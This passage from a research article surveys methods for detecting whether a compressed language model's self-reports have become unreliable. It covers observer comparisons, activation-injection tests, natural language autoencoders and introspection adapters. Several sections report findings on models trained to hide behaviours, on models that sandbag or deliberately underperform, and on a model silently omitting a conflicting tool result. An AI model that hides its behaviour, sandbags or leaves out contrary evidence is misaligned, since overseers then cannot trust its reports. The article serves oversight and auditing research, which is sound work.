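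## Which signs would reveal a corrupted self-report?

A compressed model's self-reports may have been wrong before compression, so researchers need to give the model the same tests before and after and compare the results. The table lists seven changes worth looking for.

| Sign | Clinical pattern | How to measure it in a model | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports get less accurate but stay fluent and confident | R, who had lost his sense of smell, denied it and explained away his failures | Score accuracy, fluency and stated confidence separately | The model sounds equally confident about everything |
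| Wrong self-reports move towards an outsider's guess | P.S., a split-brain patient, said the shovel was for a chicken shed | Have other models guess the answers, and count how many wrong reports match the guesses | The damaged model gives more commonplace answers to all questions |
| The model loses its advantage over an observer with the same evidence | Paralysed patients overrate abilities that their caregivers judge realistically | Subtract the observer's accuracy from the model's | The damaged model's behaviour has become easier to predict |
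| Reports stop changing when researchers change the reported state | P.S. would probably have given the same reason if a garden had led him to the shovel | Patch or inject a state, or train in a new behaviour, and check whether the report follows | The change was too weak to affect anything |
| Probes find what the report omits | Some patients deny their paralysis but stay in bed | Compare a probe's accuracy with the report's | The network contains the information but never used it |
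| First-person reports fail while third-person judgements succeed | Some patients overrate themselves but not an examiner "in my present state" | Ask about "you" and about another model described in the same way | Training has taught the model to deny things about itself |
| "No problem" answers rise without a matching rise in false alarms | Patients with anosognosia deny a real paralysis | Ask about real and absent faults, and count missed faults and false alarms | The model has become more reluctant to report any fault |

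If a model's self-reports drift towards what outsiders would guess about it, the drift shows up only where those guesses are wrong. It is therefore easier to detect in a model with arbitrary preferences, like the one Atkinson and colleagues trained, because outsiders are less likely to guess those preferences correctly.

The last sign is easy to misread because a rise in "no problem" answers can mean three different things. Suppose an intact model reports 80% of real faults and also reports a fault in 20% of cases without one. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes cases with faults from cases without them, is 1.68. After compression, it reports only 50% of real faults.

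- If its false alarms stay at 20%, d′ falls to 0.84, so it has become worse at detecting faults.
- If they fall to 5%, d′ is 1.64, almost the same as before, so it has mainly become more reluctant to report a fault.
- If they rise to 50%, d′ is 0, and its answers no longer depend on whether there is a fault.

Only the first case resembles anosognosia, and a researcher who asked about real faults alone could not distinguish it from the other two.

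### Comparing a model with an observer

People can tell whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to look for evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a special route to one's own mental states. To test whether a model has it, researchers can give a second model the same visible evidence and ask it the same question about the first. If the second model answers just as accurately, an outsider could have worked out everything in the first model's self-reports.

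Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used an early version of this test in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character, and trained another model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. In one comparison, the first model predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the other model. When the researchers changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. But on some other tasks, models had no advantage in predicting themselves.

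Singh and colleagues point out that a model could make these predictions by simulating its answer to the hypothetical question. If so, a compressed model would run the simulation on its compressed weights, and its predictions might stay accurate even if it had no awareness of the damage.

The choice of observer also matters. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that an unrelated model may be a poor observer just because it learned from different data. So they compared each model with a range of others, from unrelated models to nearly identical ones that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

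Their test used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. A model's internal preference is the difference between the log probabilities it gives to the two sentences:

preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, then checked whose internal preferences its answers matched. If models have privileged access to their own preferences, their answers should match those preferences better than they match a very similar model's. Across 21 open models, the researchers found no such advantage once they accounted for how similar the models were. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not train the models to predict their own behavior, which may explain the different results.

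A compressed model can be compared with its uncompressed original, which is very similar to it. If the original predicts the compressed model's behaviour as well as the compressed model does, the compressed model has no special information about what compression changed. If the compressed model's self-reports described the original better than the compressed version, that would be even stronger evidence of corruption.

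In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) also require, as part of their definition of introspection, that a model's way of learning about an internal state be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model that fails this condition to someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter used during the night, and correctly reports a fever. The report is true and depends on the person's temperature, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

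One test used temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when it asked for a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its text, and they did no better than guessing at either.

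The simple classifier given only two names from each question showed that even an observer with access to only the question can be hard to outperform. In a similar experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict labels based on its own activations as it read sentences about right and wrong behaviour. When Singh and colleagues used labels with no link to the sentences' meaning, its accuracy fell almost to chance.

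There is also evidence for privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its other behaviour. The researchers then replaced these explanations with ones from models of other families that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were consistently more useful for prediction, even when the other models were stronger. But a closely related model might have explained the answers just as well, as an earlier version of Llama did in Li and colleagues' study.

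An engineer checking a compressed model can mostly ignore whether privileged access counts as introspection, because self-reports that are more accurate than a good observer's judgments are useful either way.

### Testing reports of a hidden change

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, combined an observer with several other controls. The study altered the activations of eight open models, with up to 15 billion parameters, as they processed ordinary test questions. It then asked each model whether its computation had changed, and compared the answers with those from three other conditions:

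- sham runs, in which nothing changed;
- random disturbances, adjusted to affect the model's output as much as the main alteration did;
- a text-only observer, an unaltered copy of the model that saw only the visible text.

Without the sham runs, in which nothing was altered, both models' answers could have been seriously misread. Mistral-7B reported a change in 94.9% of its readable answers after an alteration, but also in 89.5% of sham runs. Qwen2.5-7B always said that nothing had changed. Neither model's answers were much use for telling whether its activations had been altered.

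A random change usually disrupts a network less than a meaningful change of the same size, so it matters that random disturbances are matched by their effect. Ferrara achieved a close match only for Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral-7B, the random disturbance had about 40% more effect than the alteration, and for the other six models Ferrara matched the two only by size. In seven of the eight models, reports of a change were more common after the random disturbance than after the main alteration. Where the reports reflect anything, they therefore seem to reflect general disruption.

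In the largest test, with 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the models' answers distinguished altered from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Ferrara then used an equivalence test to estimate the largest effect the study could have missed, which was 0.15 percentage points above chance. Engineers need this kind of test to claim that compression has not harmed a model's self-reports, because a small study can easily miss a real decline.

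The limit is less certain than it looks because it excludes answers that the software could not read. When Ferrara counted those answers as failures to report a change, the result fell below chance. In another set of tests, 14.4% of answers were unreadable after an alteration, compared with 11.1% in sham runs. Damaged models may also produce more garbled answers, so researchers should report how many they excluded.

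Models that could not report the changes still contained information about them. A probe distinguished altered from sham runs 95.8% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% of the time in Mistral-7B. Qwen's stated confidence also differed, averaging 62% after an alteration and 86% in sham runs, even though the model said "no change" every time.

Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report one kind of alteration, and its reports were correct on all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. This copy would suit a damage study because, unlike the untrained models, it has an ability that compression could remove.

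The negative results may depend on the details of the test. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance in this study, but it located injected concepts well above chance in a test by Zou and colleagues, who had selected the easiest concepts. OLMo 3 32B located disturbances 89.6% of the time when they were made at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when Rubin and colleagues made changes of the same relative size six layers later. Compression might shift the layers at which a model is sensitive to such changes, so researchers should test several layers before they conclude that a compressed model can no longer locate them.

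### Reading activations without asking

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary English without requiring researchers to decide in advance what to look for. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original.

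In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflicting result. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer, which its reply left out. A separate method, which traces how features inside the network affect the output, supported this account.

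But these descriptions can also be confabulated. They often include false details about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring words. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then testing them in other ways.

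Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in what the training rewards. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description claiming that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the score might hardly change if the second were replaced with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class.

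Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the descriptions capture more than this. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that the experiment tested the claim by changing the model's behaviour, not by measuring how well the description reconstructed the activation. This is right, so the tool is most trustworthy when researchers can run such an experiment. A claim that a model believes it is being tested is much harder to check, because the same activations might only reflect that the prompt looks artificial.

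Other studies disagree about how serious these problems are. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Chen's alternative training method kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial but stayed roughly flat during training.

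*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting where the truth was known, verbalizers and reconstructors developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own autoencoders, which worked nearly as well after they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the reconstructor still cannot be expected to distinguish a true account of a conversation from a fluent false one, because its training never requires it to rule out rival accounts.

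An autoencoder trained on the original model might also describe the activations of a model damaged by compression inaccurately. Researchers should first check how well it reconstructs those activations. If reconstruction is much worse than it was for the original model, strange descriptions may come from errors in the autoencoder.

An introspection adapter is a set of trained weights added to a model to help it answer questions about itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave many copies of Llama-3.3-70B different known behaviours, such as downplaying fire risks, and trained a single adapter to make each copy describe its own. They then tested the adapter on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide behaviours such as excessive deference to users. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with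 53% with the next best tool.

An adapter could help show whether a compressed model has lost information or lost the ability to report it. In Qwen3-14B, a very small adapter in one layer worked 68.9% as well as a full one, which suggests that much of the information was already easy to reach. If a small adapter restores a compressed model's self-reports, compression has probably not destroyed the information behind them.

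The main weakness is false positives. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to models without the behaviours it had learned to report, it often made them describe those behaviours anyway. With one adapter, two models that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, reported doing so in 33.0% of their answers, but comparable models that did not sandbag also reported it in 15.8% of theirs. Researchers would need to try the same adapter on the intact model, or they might mistake the adapter's effects for signs of damage.

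Attribution similarity, which compares the parts of a network behind its choices with those behind its reports, also requires access to the network's internals.

### An invented example

Suppose a model has learned arbitrary preferences and makes 1,000 choices between products. After each choice, it reports which of five attributes mattered most. Researchers check the report by changing one attribute at a time to find which affects the choice most. A different model, the observer, is given the same product descriptions and the choice, and predicts which attribute mattered most. The researchers repeat the test after compressing the first model, and again with random lesions that lower task accuracy by the same amount. All the figures below are invented.

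| | Task accuracy | Self-report accuracy | Observer's accuracy | Advantage over observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80% | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Compressed | 78% | 46% | 45% | 1 point |
| Random lesions (average) | 78% | 58% | 45% | 13 points |

Compression lowered self-report accuracy by 14 points, while random lesions that reduced task performance equally lowered it by an average of only 2. General damage is therefore a poor explanation for most of the decline, as long as the individual lesions gave results close to that average. If some of them also reduced self-report accuracy to 46%, as compression did, the compressed model's result would not be unusual.

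The margin of error on the 14-point fall also depends on the number of questions. It is about 4 points with 1,000 questions but would be almost 14 with 100, in which case the fall could be little more than chance.

After compression, the researchers also need to work out again which attributes drive the model's choices, because compression may have changed them. If they scored the compressed model's reports against the intact model's reasons, they might mark an accurate report as wrong.

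The researchers should compare the model's answers with the observer's one by one, because the near tie between 46% and 45% does not show that the model now guesses like an outsider. If it does, the two would usually name the same attribute, including when both were wrong. But the model might be right about different choices from the observer. If the two were right independently of each other, both would be right on only about 21% of choices (0.46 × 0.45).

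A probe or a small adapter might still recover the information, so these figures also would not show that it had disappeared. Compression might instead have damaged a more general ability, such as comparing attributes or understanding the question. Control reports about another model's choices, matched for difficulty, would help rule this out.

### What an outside auditor could test

An auditor who can only send prompts to both versions of the model could reproduce most of the first two rows of the table, because changing the products' attributes and asking a second model to guess require no access to activations. The auditor could also swap explanations between models, as in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, and see which best predict what the model does next.

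The auditor could check for several other signs using only carefully chosen prompts. These could ask about "you" and about "another model", or about faults that the model has and others that it doesn't. If the supplier allows customers to train the model further, the auditor could also give it a new preference and check whether its reports change to match.

The auditor could not make matched random lesions, so general damage would be harder to rule out. If the supplier offers other compressed versions with similar task scores, they would be a partial substitute. If those versions all had self-report accuracy near 58%, the version at 46% would stand out.

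If the supplier offers only the compressed model, the auditor would see 46% against the observer's 45%. That would be a good reason not to rely on the model's explanations, but the auditor could not tell whether compression had made them worse.
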